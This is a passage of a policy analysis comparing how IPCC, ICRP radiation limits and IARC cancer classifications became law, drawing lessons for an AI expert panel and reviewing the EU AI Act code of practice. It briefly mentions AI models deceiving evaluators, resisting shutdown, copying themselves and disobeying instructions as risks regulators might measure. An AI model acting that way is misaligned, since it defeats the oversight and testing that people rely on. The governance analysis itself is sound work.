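IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to express how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one of which expresses confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and the level does not represent a probability.

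The second scale is for findings to which the authors can attach a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They must also describe in the chapter how they reached each judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before the discussion starts.

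The Singapore Consensus warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years, but it gives the warning no such label. IPCC authors would have had to give a probability, a confidence level, or at least a description of the evidence and agreement behind the warning. A regulator would then have known much more about what the contributors believed.

Neither scale measures how much risk is acceptable. People may tolerate a minor harm that is "very likely" but not a "very unlikely" harm that would kill millions.

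### How the panel's methods became binding

A country must count its emissions to keep a promise to cut them and to show that it has done so. In 1999, the IPCC set up a Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories to write methods for counting them. An inventory is a country's account of the greenhouse gases it emits into and removes from the atmosphere.

The simplest way to estimate emissions is to multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. If a country has one million dairy cows and each emits 100 kilograms of methane a year, the herd emits 100,000 tonnes a year. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines set out three tiers of methods. Tier 1 relies mainly on default emission factors, while the higher tiers use national data or detailed models. Under the guidelines, countries should use the higher tiers for their "key categories", the largest sources that together make up 95 per cent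 of the total.

Governments review these guidelines less closely than they review the summaries for policymakers, even though countries must follow the guidelines and the summaries are not binding. Under the IPCC procedures, governments adopt the overview chapter section by section and accept the rest without discussing each line. They could allow this lighter review because the guidelines had no legal force until the same governments gave it to them in the climate negotiations.

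Governments made the 2006 IPCC guidelines mandatory in stages. From 2015, developed countries had to use reporting rules based on them, under a decision by the UNFCCC (2013). At that time, developing countries were only encouraged to use the older 1996 guidance, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *National greenhouse gas inventories* (2018). In December 2018, governments adopted common reporting rules for the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). These state that "Each Party shall use the 2006 IPCC Guidelines".

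The IPCC cannot change this obligation by publishing a newer version, which becomes compulsory only if governments agree. The Transparency Partnership's *IPCC update on guidelines for national GHG inventories* explains that the panel's 2019 Refinement fills gaps and replaces outdated science in the 2006 guidelines but does not replace the guidelines themselves. The UNFCCC's *Draft CMA decision on methodological issues under the Paris Agreement* (2021), which the president of the Glasgow climate conference proposed, left countries free to decide whether to use the Refinement.

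Governments also decided how much precision to demand. A country may use its own methods if it explains them and they are consistent with the guidelines, and may use Tier 1 for a key category if it lacks the resources for a higher-tier method. It may leave out a source that probably emits less than 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. The sources it leaves out on these grounds must together stay below 0.1 per cent of the national total. Developing countries that need flexibility can use limits twice as high.

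The duty to use the guidelines is only weakly enforced. Experts review the reports, but the UNFCCC rules describe the system as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". National or regional law can go further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999* (2018) requires member states to use at least Tier 2 methods for some kinds of land use, and EU courts can enforce that requirement.

### Counting a tonne of methane

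Countries emit several greenhouse gases, and a single national total requires a common unit. Tonne for tonne, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but it leaves the atmosphere much sooner. The IPCC compares gases by their global warming potential (GWP), which is calculated like this:

GWP over a period = heat trapped by one tonne of the gas over that period ÷ heat trapped by one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period

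Multiplying the tonnes of a gas by its GWP gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a history of the relevant decisions, compares GWP values to exchange rates.

The factor used to convert methane emissions into carbon dioxide equivalents has risen as scientists have improved their estimates. The table below combines values from the Offset Guide (2019) with the dates governments adopted them.

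| IPCC report | Methane's GWP over 20 years | Methane's GWP over 100 years | When governments adopted the 100-year value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1996) | 56 | 21 | 1997, for the Kyoto Protocol, and 2002, for national reports |
| Third (2001) | 62 | 23 | They kept 21 |
| Fourth (2007) | 72 | 25 | 2011, for the second Kyoto period, and 2013, for developed countries' reports from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 84 | 28 | 2018, for the Paris Agreement, and 2022, for all reports under the UNFCCC |

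One tonne of methane has therefore counted as 21, 25 and 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide in official totals. A herd that emits 100,000 tonnes of methane would contribute 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the first value and 2.8 million under the last, a third more for the same amount of methane. The Paris rules require countries to recalculate earlier years so that a change of method does not look like a change in emissions.

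The IPCC produced all four values, but governments decided which to use and when. They reaffirmed 21 in 2002, a year after the panel published 23. When they adopted the values in the Fifth Assessment Report, they excluded its separate, slightly higher figure for methane from fossil sources, so a tonne of methane from a leaking gas pipe counts the same as a tonne from a cow. The IPCC presented newer findings from its Sixth Assessment Report to governments in 2023, but the UNFCCC decision of 2022 gives them until 2028 to consider an update.

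Different purposes can also call for different values. The UNFCCC board that oversees one system of carbon credits told projects to use the lowest 100-year value from the IPCC reports for each gas. A project that prevents a tonne of methane emissions can claim a reduction of only 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The low figure is cautious for credits because it limits how many a project can sell, but in a national inventory it would make emissions look smaller.

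### Why 100 years

Methane's carbon dioxide equivalent depends heavily on the period chosen. In the Fifth Assessment Report, a tonne of methane counts as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 28 over 100. Choosing the shorter period triples the figure, while 17 years of research raised the 100-year value by only a third.

The difference arises because the gases stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time. In *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, Sarofim and Giordano (2018) calculated that a century after a pulse of each gas, 0.04 per cent of methane's initial heating effect remains, compared with 22 per cent of carbon dioxide's. A longer period therefore adds more heating from carbon dioxide than from methane, which makes methane look less important.

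Physics determines the ratio for any given period, but not which period to use. In 1990, the IPCC offered 20, 100 and 500 years only as "candidates for discussion", according to slides from an event held by the UNFCCC (2014). The slides include the question of whether the Kyoto negotiators simply picked the middle period. The IPCC wrote in its Fifth Assessment Report that there was "no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices".

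Sarofim and Giordano calculated how much weight each GWP time horizon implicitly gives to future damage. They modelled the warming and economic damage from a pulse of each gas, then looked for the discount rate (the yearly reduction in the weight given to future damage) at which the ratio of methane damage to carbon dioxide damage matched each GWP. The 100-year value corresponded to a rate of 3.3 per cent a year and the 20-year value to 12.6 per cent. At 3.3 per cent, $100 of damage in 20 years' time counts as about $52 today, and at 12.6 per cent it counts as about $9.

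A rate of 3.3 per cent is within the range economists often use for climate change, which makes 100 years defensible. But the result depends on assumptions about economic growth and how damage increases with temperature, and an earlier study using a similar approach produced a rate of 1.75 per cent. People also disagree about how much weight to give harm to future generations, and more climate data will not settle that disagreement.

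The choice may matter less for policy than one would expect from the numbers. One modelling study found that meeting a climate target cost about the same with the 20-year and 100-year values, although the 500-year value raised costs by 18 per cent. In such models, many methane cuts are either cheap enough to be worth making under any of the values, such as fixing gas leaks, or too expensive under all of them, such as cutting emissions from cattle. The study stopped in 2100, so it may have understated the benefits of using a longer period.

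### Who chose 2°C and 1.5°C

GWP makes it possible to add up emissions but does not indicate how much warming is too much. The 1992 convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but sets no temperature limit. In 2001, the IPCC wrote that science could inform decisions about what was dangerous, but that these decisions were value judgements made through social and political processes.

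The 2°C limit is older than the IPCC. In the 1970s, the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. His argument was a rough one based on the climate's history, and it did not show that harm would suddenly increase at 2°C. EU environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a group of governments recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, although the IPCC had never recommended that limit. The following year in Cancun, governments made the limit a formal goal under the UN climate convention.

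Small island states and many of the poorest countries wanted a limit of 1.5°C, because rising seas and other effects threatened them at lower levels of warming. The Cancun agreement therefore included a review of whether to strengthen the goal. Governments planned to use IPCC reports in this review, and to hold later reviews after each assessment report or at least every seven years (IPCC, 2018). The experts who advised the first review concluded in 2015 that governments should not regard warming of up to 2°C as safe.

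Later that year in Paris, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. The report, published in 2018, projected that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. The panel described the consequences of warming levels that governments had already chosen, much as the crash studies give the risk at each blood-alcohol level without setting the legal limit.

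In practice, the panel influenced the targets governments chose. Its 2007 report gave ranges of emission cuts for developed countries that were consistent with different levels of greenhouse gases, and negotiators used them as reference points. Its special report on 1.5°C of warming found that staying within that limit would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, and many governments then adopted that date as a target. Both findings describe what must happen if governments want a certain outcome. But a finding about one target makes that target easier to adopt, and Buck and colleagues note that the panel can lend legitimacy to particular courses of action while remaining neutral in principle.

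Even the temperature goals are incomplete criteria, because governments chose an acceptable level of warming but left out most of the decision rule. The Paris Agreement does not divide the permitted warming among countries, each of which sets its own emissions target, and it has no penalty that applies if the world passes 1.5°C.

### What an AI panel would be copying

The IPCC supplied the method countries use to count their emissions, including the methane value and the inventory guidelines, and governments made it compulsory. The method does not determine how much warming is acceptable. Governments chose that level themselves and expressed it in the temperature goals.

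People who propose an IPCC for AI usually have in mind the IPCC's assessment reports, and the existing AI panels produce similar reports. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC and argues that keeping assessment separate from regulation protects scientific credibility. The IPCC's inventory guidelines show that a panel can write detailed methods and still maintain this separation, as long as someone else decides whether the methods become binding.

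To give regulators something similar, an AI panel would have to write a testing manual. For a dangerous ability such as helping novices make weapons, the manual could specify the tasks, the tools available to the model, how hard testers must try to draw out the ability, and how to report uncertainty. It could also require testers to retest old models when a test changes, as countries recalculate their earlier emissions. A government could then make the manual compulsory and set the highest result it would accept.

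The manual would contain choices like the 100-year period. Testers who spend $10,000 trying to draw out an ability may find more of it than testers who spend $1,000, and no scientific argument determines how much they should spend. The panel could follow the IPCC's 1990 example by explaining how results change with the budget and letting governments choose the budget.

Making the measurements reliable would be harder. A tonne of methane is the same in every country, and governments can sometimes check an emissions inventory against a second method. Under the Paris rules, for instance, they should compare their estimates of carbon dioxide from burning fuel with a separate calculation based on the national fuel supply. AI testers rarely have a second method, and because of the evaluation gap, even a precise test score may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

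An AI manual would also have to become binding much faster. The first reports under the Paris rules were due at the end of 2024, 18 years after the IPCC finished the guidelines. That delay was tolerable because the way cows and power stations produce greenhouse gases had changed little. AI tests can become outdated within months, so governments would have to either approve new versions quickly or let another body approve them.

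## Radiation limits and cancer classifications

In radiation protection, an independent body of experts goes further than the IPCC by recommending limits, and most countries have based their laws on its advice. The World Health Organization's cancer agency recommends no limits, but its classifications trigger legal duties in California.

### Who sets radiation limits

The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955. Its experts come from 31 countries, according to the *BOOKLET to Provide Basic Information Regarding Health Effects of Radiation* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explained in a report to the General Assembly that these experts review published research and documents from governments and UN agencies, then estimate how much radiation people receive and how it affects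 them.

UNSCEAR assesses the evidence, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) uses it to recommend limits. The ICRP is a charity, founded in 1928, whose main commission has 12 members and a chair. Most of its experts are biologists, doctors and physicists. The ICRP approved the current general recommendations in 2007, after eight years of discussion and two public consultations.

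The ICRP has no legal power, so its limits become binding only when others adopt them. The IAEA's governing body has decided that the agency's international safety standards must take the ICRP's recommendations into account. The ICRP's 1977 recommendations led to new IAEA standards in 1982, and its 1990 recommendations led to new ones in 1996. Governments then write their own laws. Japan's government, for example, consulted both the ICRP's recommendations and the IAEA's standards, according to its Ministry of the Environment.

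The limits apply to effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). Effective dose is the energy a body absorbs, adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. Nobody can measure it directly, so specialists calculate it using standard models of the human body. These models are uncertain, but for regulatory purposes ICRP treats their values as fixed by convention. Two inspectors with the same readings should therefore calculate the same dose, even if it is slightly wrong for the person exposed.

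The ICRP recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year from regulated sources for the public. For workers, it recommends 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. Neither limit covers the radiation patients receive in medical treatment.

The two limits differ because of a judgement about fairness. ICRP caps doses at 1 mSv or less for people who get little or no direct benefit from the source, such as a power station's neighbours. It accepts higher doses for people who do benefit, such as the station's employees, whom the employer can also train and monitor. It acknowledges that choosing limits "necessarily includes societal judgements" and that other societies might judge differently.

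The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the ICRP's limit for the public in 1991 but kept an older limit of 50 mSv a year for workers. It had chosen the worker limit so that the risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death at work in other industries. When the ICRP lowered its recommendation to 20 mSv, the NRC declined to follow, citing its own regulatory experience. In 2012 the commissioners again rejected a staff proposal to prepare the case for a lower limit.

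### The risk from one millisievert

ICRP estimates that radiation adds about 5 per cent per sievert to a person's lifetime risk of death, almost entirely through cancer. This is a rounded average for both sexes and all ages. The added risk from 1 mSv, which is 0.001 Sv, is therefore:

0.001 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers). For someone with that average risk, a year of radiation exposure at the public limit would raise that risk to roughly 20.005 per cent.

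| Exposure | Total dose | Added lifetime risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| One year at the public limit | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| One year at the ICRP's average limit for workers | 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 |
| One year at the US limit for workers | 50 mSv | 1 in 400 |
| 70 years at the public limit | 70 mSv | About 1 in 290 |

These figures show how much risk the limits allow if the ICRP's estimate is right, but they are a poor way to predict deaths. The ICRP advises against multiplying trivial doses by large populations to estimate cancer deaths, because the effects of such doses are too uncertain.

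### The linear no-threshold assumption

Very high radiation doses damage tissue, but ICRP judges that no tissue noticeably loses function below about 100 mSv. A dose limit can therefore prevent this kind of injury completely. Cancer is harder to prevent with a limit, because researchers have not found a dose below which the risk disappears.

Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. Researchers had published 47 years of data on the survivors' cancer deaths by the time the ICRP wrote its 2007 recommendations. Their cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, but below about 100 mSv, a hundred times the public limit, the effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in cancer rates. An IAEA safety report therefore distinguishes between high doses, where experts may be able to attribute an illness to radiation, and low doses, where they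 can only infer a risk.

To estimate that risk, the ICRP assumes that the straight line continues down to zero. Under this linear no-threshold (LNT) model, half the dose carries half the risk, and every dose carries some risk. The slope also involves judgement. Experiments on cells and animals suggest that radiation does less harm per unit when people receive it slowly or in small amounts, so the ICRP divides the risk seen at high doses by two, a figure it calls a "broad whole number judgement". An American committee that reviewed similar evidence chose 1.5, which would make the estimated risk a third higher.

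Critics of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model object that cells can repair damaged DNA, which might make very small doses harmless. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued for a practical threshold. Some go further and believe low doses are good for health, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 petitioners asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to drop the LNT model on these grounds, double the limit for workers and raise the public limit to match. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that none of the authoritative scientific bodies supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

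At a public meeting in July 2025, a representative of the Health Physics Society pointed out that current standards rest on evidence from people who received very high doses, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Other speakers argued that recent science still supported the model. The critics are right that nobody has confirmed the linear relationship between dose and risk at low doses, and ICRP doubts that anyone will. But without that evidence, the critics can't show where a threshold would be either.

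The ICRP accepts that science cannot separate "safe" doses from "dangerous" ones. It openly chose an acceptable level of risk instead of waiting for better data.

### The American reconsideration

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its use of the LNT model and of the rule that doses must be "as low as is reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. This rule applies even below the dose limits, so a company whose workers receive 10 mSv a year, well within the American limit, must still take reasonable steps to reduce the dose. The order, as quoted by Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, says that the model and the rule "lack sound scientific basis". He also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, which would require few precautions for doses below them.

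The proposal that NRC (2026) announced on 1 July kept the linear model because no alternative both has scientific consensus and is ready for regulators to use. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer. NRC cited an analysis of low-dose studies that found any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the American limit for workers. Setting that limit at a proven safe dose would therefore have meant lowering it.

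The NRC proposed dropping ALARA instead. In its view, companies had come to treat "as low as reasonably achievable" as "as low as possible" and spent money on reductions too small to matter. Under the proposal, each duty would begin at a set dose. Companies would still have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv, but they could decline further protection if it cost too much.

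Zhang reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable maximum. One person-rem is 10 mSv received by one person, or the same total shared among several. At the ICRP's rate, avoiding one person-rem prevents 0.0005 deaths, so $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million per death avoided.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had made the same complaint about how companies apply ALARA. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical reason to change ALARA or the use of the LNT model. The economic case does not look urgent. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, a modest sum for rules that cover commercial reactors, hospitals and universities, although it could not put a value on every benefit.

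McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the limits themselves were not changing. The standard limits would stay the same, but companies could apply for higher public limits case by case. Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could therefore receive more radiation than they do now. The NRC took comments until 31 August, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. In late July, the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without public consultation.

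The president had criticised the science, but the NRC left it almost unchanged and proposed to change what companies must do when radiation exposure is below the limit. It could do this because the risk estimate had always been separate from the decision about how much to spend on reducing that risk.

### What radiation experts had to work with

AI regulators have no equivalent of the millisievert, a unit of radiation dose. A worker's doses from two different machines can be added together, and at high doses the total has a well-documented relationship to deaths. Nobody knows how to add a model's tendency to deceive evaluators to its tendency to resist shutdown, or how many deaths to expect from the total. Researchers have also tracked the doses and health of atomic bomb survivors for decades, and no comparable group exists for AI.

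Extrapolation is also harder for AI than for radiation. Radiation experts used studies of large exposures to estimate the effects of small ones, whereas AI experts have mostly seen limited incidents, such as the one at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and have to estimate the chance of much worse ones. Assuming a straight-line relationship is cautious when estimating risk at lower doses, but it could badly underestimate the danger from an AI system whose abilities are growing.

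The ICRP set its limits without a natural threshold, a settled theory of how low doses cause cancer, or direct evidence at the doses the limits cover. An AI panel with even a crude measure of harm would not need to resolve every scientific dispute before proposing a limit.

### How the cancer agency grades evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has evaluated possible causes of cancer, or "agents", since the early 1970s. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a job or a habit. For each evaluation, a working group of outside scientists reviews the published studies and grades three kinds of evidence separately: studies of people, experiments on animals, and research into how the agent might cause cancer. The group then combines the grades into a classification.

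| Group | IARC's description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Tobacco smoking, ionising radiation, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Red meat, glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | Aspartame |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Coffee |

Convincing evidence from studies of people is enough to put an agent in Group 1. Many agents in Group 2A are there because the evidence is limited in people but sufficient in animals. "Limited" means that researchers have found a credible link but cannot rule out chance or other explanations.

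IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, which is its hazard. Risk is the chance that it will do so at a particular level of exposure. Tobacco and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, but their risks are very different, so it would be a mistake to read the groups as a ranking of danger. When IARC classified processed meat in 2015, it cited estimates that diets high in processed meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from tobacco.

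An IARC classification therefore gives much less of what a criterion needs than an ICRP limit does. It rates the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, but includes no dose, threshold or instruction to regulators.

### How Proposition 65 adds the missing parts

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires the state to keep a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" or to harm reproduction. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to a listed chemical, and may not discharge such chemicals into sources of drinking water. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law.

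California's own experts can add chemicals to the list, but the law also generally requires the state to list a chemical if IARC finds sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in people or animals. State officials do not repeat the scientific review or assess how much of the chemical people encounter.

A business need not give a warning if exposure at the same level over a lifetime would pose "no significant risk", which California's regulations define as no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. The business has to prove that its product meets this condition, and must give a warning if it cannot. IARC therefore identifies the hazard, and California then sets the risk threshold, the warning requirement and the rule for missing evidence.

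California's threshold is about 350 times stricter than the radiation limit. By the ICRP's estimate, a lifetime at the public limit of 1 mSv a year would cause about 350 deaths per 100,000 people. Differences between chemicals and radiation can't explain a gap that large. It mostly reflects the purposes lawmakers and experts had for each number. California's threshold triggers a label, while the radiation limit is a ceiling that few people approach.

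### Glyphosate

In March 2015, an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. The group found limited evidence linking the chemical to non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it could damage DNA.

Other agencies disagreed. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that November that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found that exposure through diet was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. The European Chemicals Agency decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called it "not likely" to cause cancer in people.

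California's law did not allow for this disagreement. The state announced in 2015 that it would list glyphosate, Monsanto sued and lost in the state courts, and the listing took effect in July 2017. California also set a level of 1,100 micrograms a day, below which no warning was required. Farm groups and Monsanto then challenged the warning in federal court, arguing that it would force businesses to make a misleading statement. A judge blocked the requirement in 2018, before it took effect. In 2019, the EPA told manufacturers that it would not approve labels carrying the warning, which it considered false.

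In November 2023 the federal appeals court for the region voted two to one to uphold a permanent ban on enforcing the warning requirement for glyphosate. Under the US Constitution's protection of free speech, governments have more freedom to require commercial warnings that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The majority held that this warning was neither, given how many agencies disagreed with IARC. California had offered a longer version that mentioned the EPA's view, but the majority found that it still gave too much weight to one side.

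The ruling did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and it left the chemical on California's list. In 2022, the same court had overturned the EPA's finding on cancer because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. The courts had therefore weakened both the classification and the strongest official rebuttal of it.

Part of the problem was that IARC classified glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic, while the list that California's voters had created included only a "known" category. The law therefore treated glyphosate and tobacco smoke alike, although IARC had put them in different groups. A warning that kept IARC's wording would have been easier to defend as factual, but the court's view of the longer version suggests that even that warning might have failed.

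The classification also had effects no legislature had planned. Tens of thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto, and their lawyers relied heavily on IARC's finding. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought the company, agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault.

### IARC's reply to its critics

IARC responded to its critics in January 2018, saying that its job was to identify hazards, the first step in assessing a risk, and that regulators were responsible for the later steps. It also rejected the charge that it classifies almost everything as carcinogenic, since it had placed about half of the roughly 1,000 agents it had evaluated in the "not classifiable" group.

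The first point describes IARC's role fairly, but it explains only some of the disagreement. The joint panel on food assessed risk from diet, so its conclusion could be compatible with IARC's. But the European Chemicals Agency assesses hazards, as IARC does, and reached a different answer to nearly the same question.

The agencies' disagreement over glyphosate is better explained by differences in the evidence they used and how they weighed it. IARC relies on studies that are publicly available in enough detail for outsiders to check. The EPA and the European agencies also considered unpublished studies submitted by manufacturers. Critics complained that IARC had ignored useful data, including then-unpublished results from a large study of American pesticide users. IARC replied that it could not rely on findings that outsiders could not examine. News reports also described changes to a draft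 of IARC's evaluation that removed statements favourable to glyphosate. According to IARC, most of these concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the working group thought gave too little information to support its conclusions.

This choice would be harder for an AI panel, because developers hold so much of the evidence about their own models. A panel that accepted only public data would miss many of the most informative tests, but if it accepted confidential results, critics could say it had taken the companies' word.

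IARC's method would otherwise be easier for an AI panel to copy than the ICRP's, because it requires no unit of dose or estimate of risk. A panel could report whether there is sufficient, limited or inadequate evidence that a particular training method leads agents to deceive their evaluators. No existing AI assessment does this in a fixed vocabulary that a law could refer to.

IARC benefits from studying agents that stay the same. The glyphosate that farmers sprayed in the 1980s is the same molecule they use today, so a study that follows people for 20 years still applies when it ends. Researchers can also give a chemical to animals under controlled conditions and repeat the experiment elsewhere. A study of one AI model may be of little use in assessing its successor, which could be released before the working group has met. A panel would do better to classify training methods or kinds of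 behaviour, which last longer than individual models, but a developer could still argue that the finding did not apply to its new system.

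## How laws could take up a consensus text

An expert document has no legal force until someone with authority gives it some. Lawmakers can do this in several ways:

- **Direct citation** means that the law names the document or its publisher. The Paris rules name the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, and Proposition 65 relies on IARC's findings.
- **A duty to follow the "state of the art" or "best practices"** names no document. A regulator or court decides what the phrase covers, and an expert text can serve as evidence.
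- **Delegated drafting** means that the legislature sets a general duty and has others write the detail. Formal standards bodies often do this work, but a legislature can also use a specially chosen group.

These routes differ in who controls later changes. If a law cites a particular edition, such as the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, the requirement stays fixed until lawmakers update it. If a law instead requires companies to follow the state of the art, the requirement changes with the science, without a vote, but a company may learn what the law required only when a regulator objects.

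### The EU code and the people who wrote it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That threshold determines which developers have these duties, but not what counts as safe.

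The detail is in a code of practice published on 10 July 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as an interim measure until formal standards bodies finish their work, which could take up to three years. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

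Three working groups drafted the chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Marta Ziosi, who has written on open problems in AI risk management, was a vice-chair of Samwald's group. Bengio was also chairing the International AI Safety Report, which is barred from recommending policy. The ban does not apply to the report's chair, so he could assess the evidence in one role and help write companies' obligations in the other.

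The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI, chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, but others also contributed to the code. The first consultation drew 427 submissions and the survey on the first draft another 354, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Companies, campaigners and academics all took part, so the code was closer to a negotiated rulebook than to a scientific assessment.

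### How the drafts changed

The second draft, from December 2024, gave researchers' views a larger role than the final text does.

| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to list | Considers whether major international documents recognise the risk, and names the International AI Safety Report's interim edition and a UN advisory body's interim report as examples | Refers generally to "international approaches" |
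| State-of-the-art evaluations | Methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators | Methods at the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" |
| Risk tiers | Where possible, comparable between companies and in line with any AI Office guidance, including on what is unacceptable | Each company defines "appropriate" tiers and justifies them |
| Performance targets | Suggested figures, such as 80 per cent of evaluations for the highest tier being state of the art | None |

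The second draft's definition would have made agreement among researchers part of a legal test. A regulator could have surveyed researchers, or used a text like the Singapore Consensus as evidence of what most of them accepted. The final glossary instead defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks. "State of the art" goes further than best practice and does not depend on providers' acceptance.

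Torchio and Goodger think the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. They cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to the Commission, and report that US officials also tried to influence the text. Experts in the working groups complained that the process became less transparent around the third draft.

Lobbying may not explain every change to the code. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report was out of date by January 2025, so naming it would have dated the code. In the second draft, the AI Office had also suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The drafters were also simplifying the text. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final version has ten.

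### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

The final chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The second draft's list also included large-scale illegal discrimination, which signatories now have to consider only as one of many possible risks.

For each of the four risks, a company must define risk tiers before it releases a model. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For example, a company might set one tier where a model helps novices complete a laboratory procedure and a higher one where it helps them design a pathogen. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is good enough.

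Samwald and colleagues set a firmer decision rule than most of the texts discussed so far. A company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model or take similar steps, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as testers failing to draw out the model's full abilities or users getting round its safeguards.

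The company sets the threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it a safeguard that companies must fix the criteria in advance, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance when a release decision is due. This is better than choosing the consequence after seeing the result, but the protection is incomplete. A company can update its framework if it records how and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but by then it may already have seen worrying test results. The record would at least make a convenient change easy to spot.

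Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions and both follow the code. The second draft's comparable tiers would have reduced this problem only if the AI Office had issued guidance on where to set them.

The criteria put less emphasis on alignment than on capabilities. The code lists "misalignment with human intent" as a possible source of risk, but companies may choose whether to include a model's propensities in their tiers. A company could define its loss-of-control tiers entirely by capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself, without setting a limit on how often the model disobeys instructions.

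### What the evaluations must show

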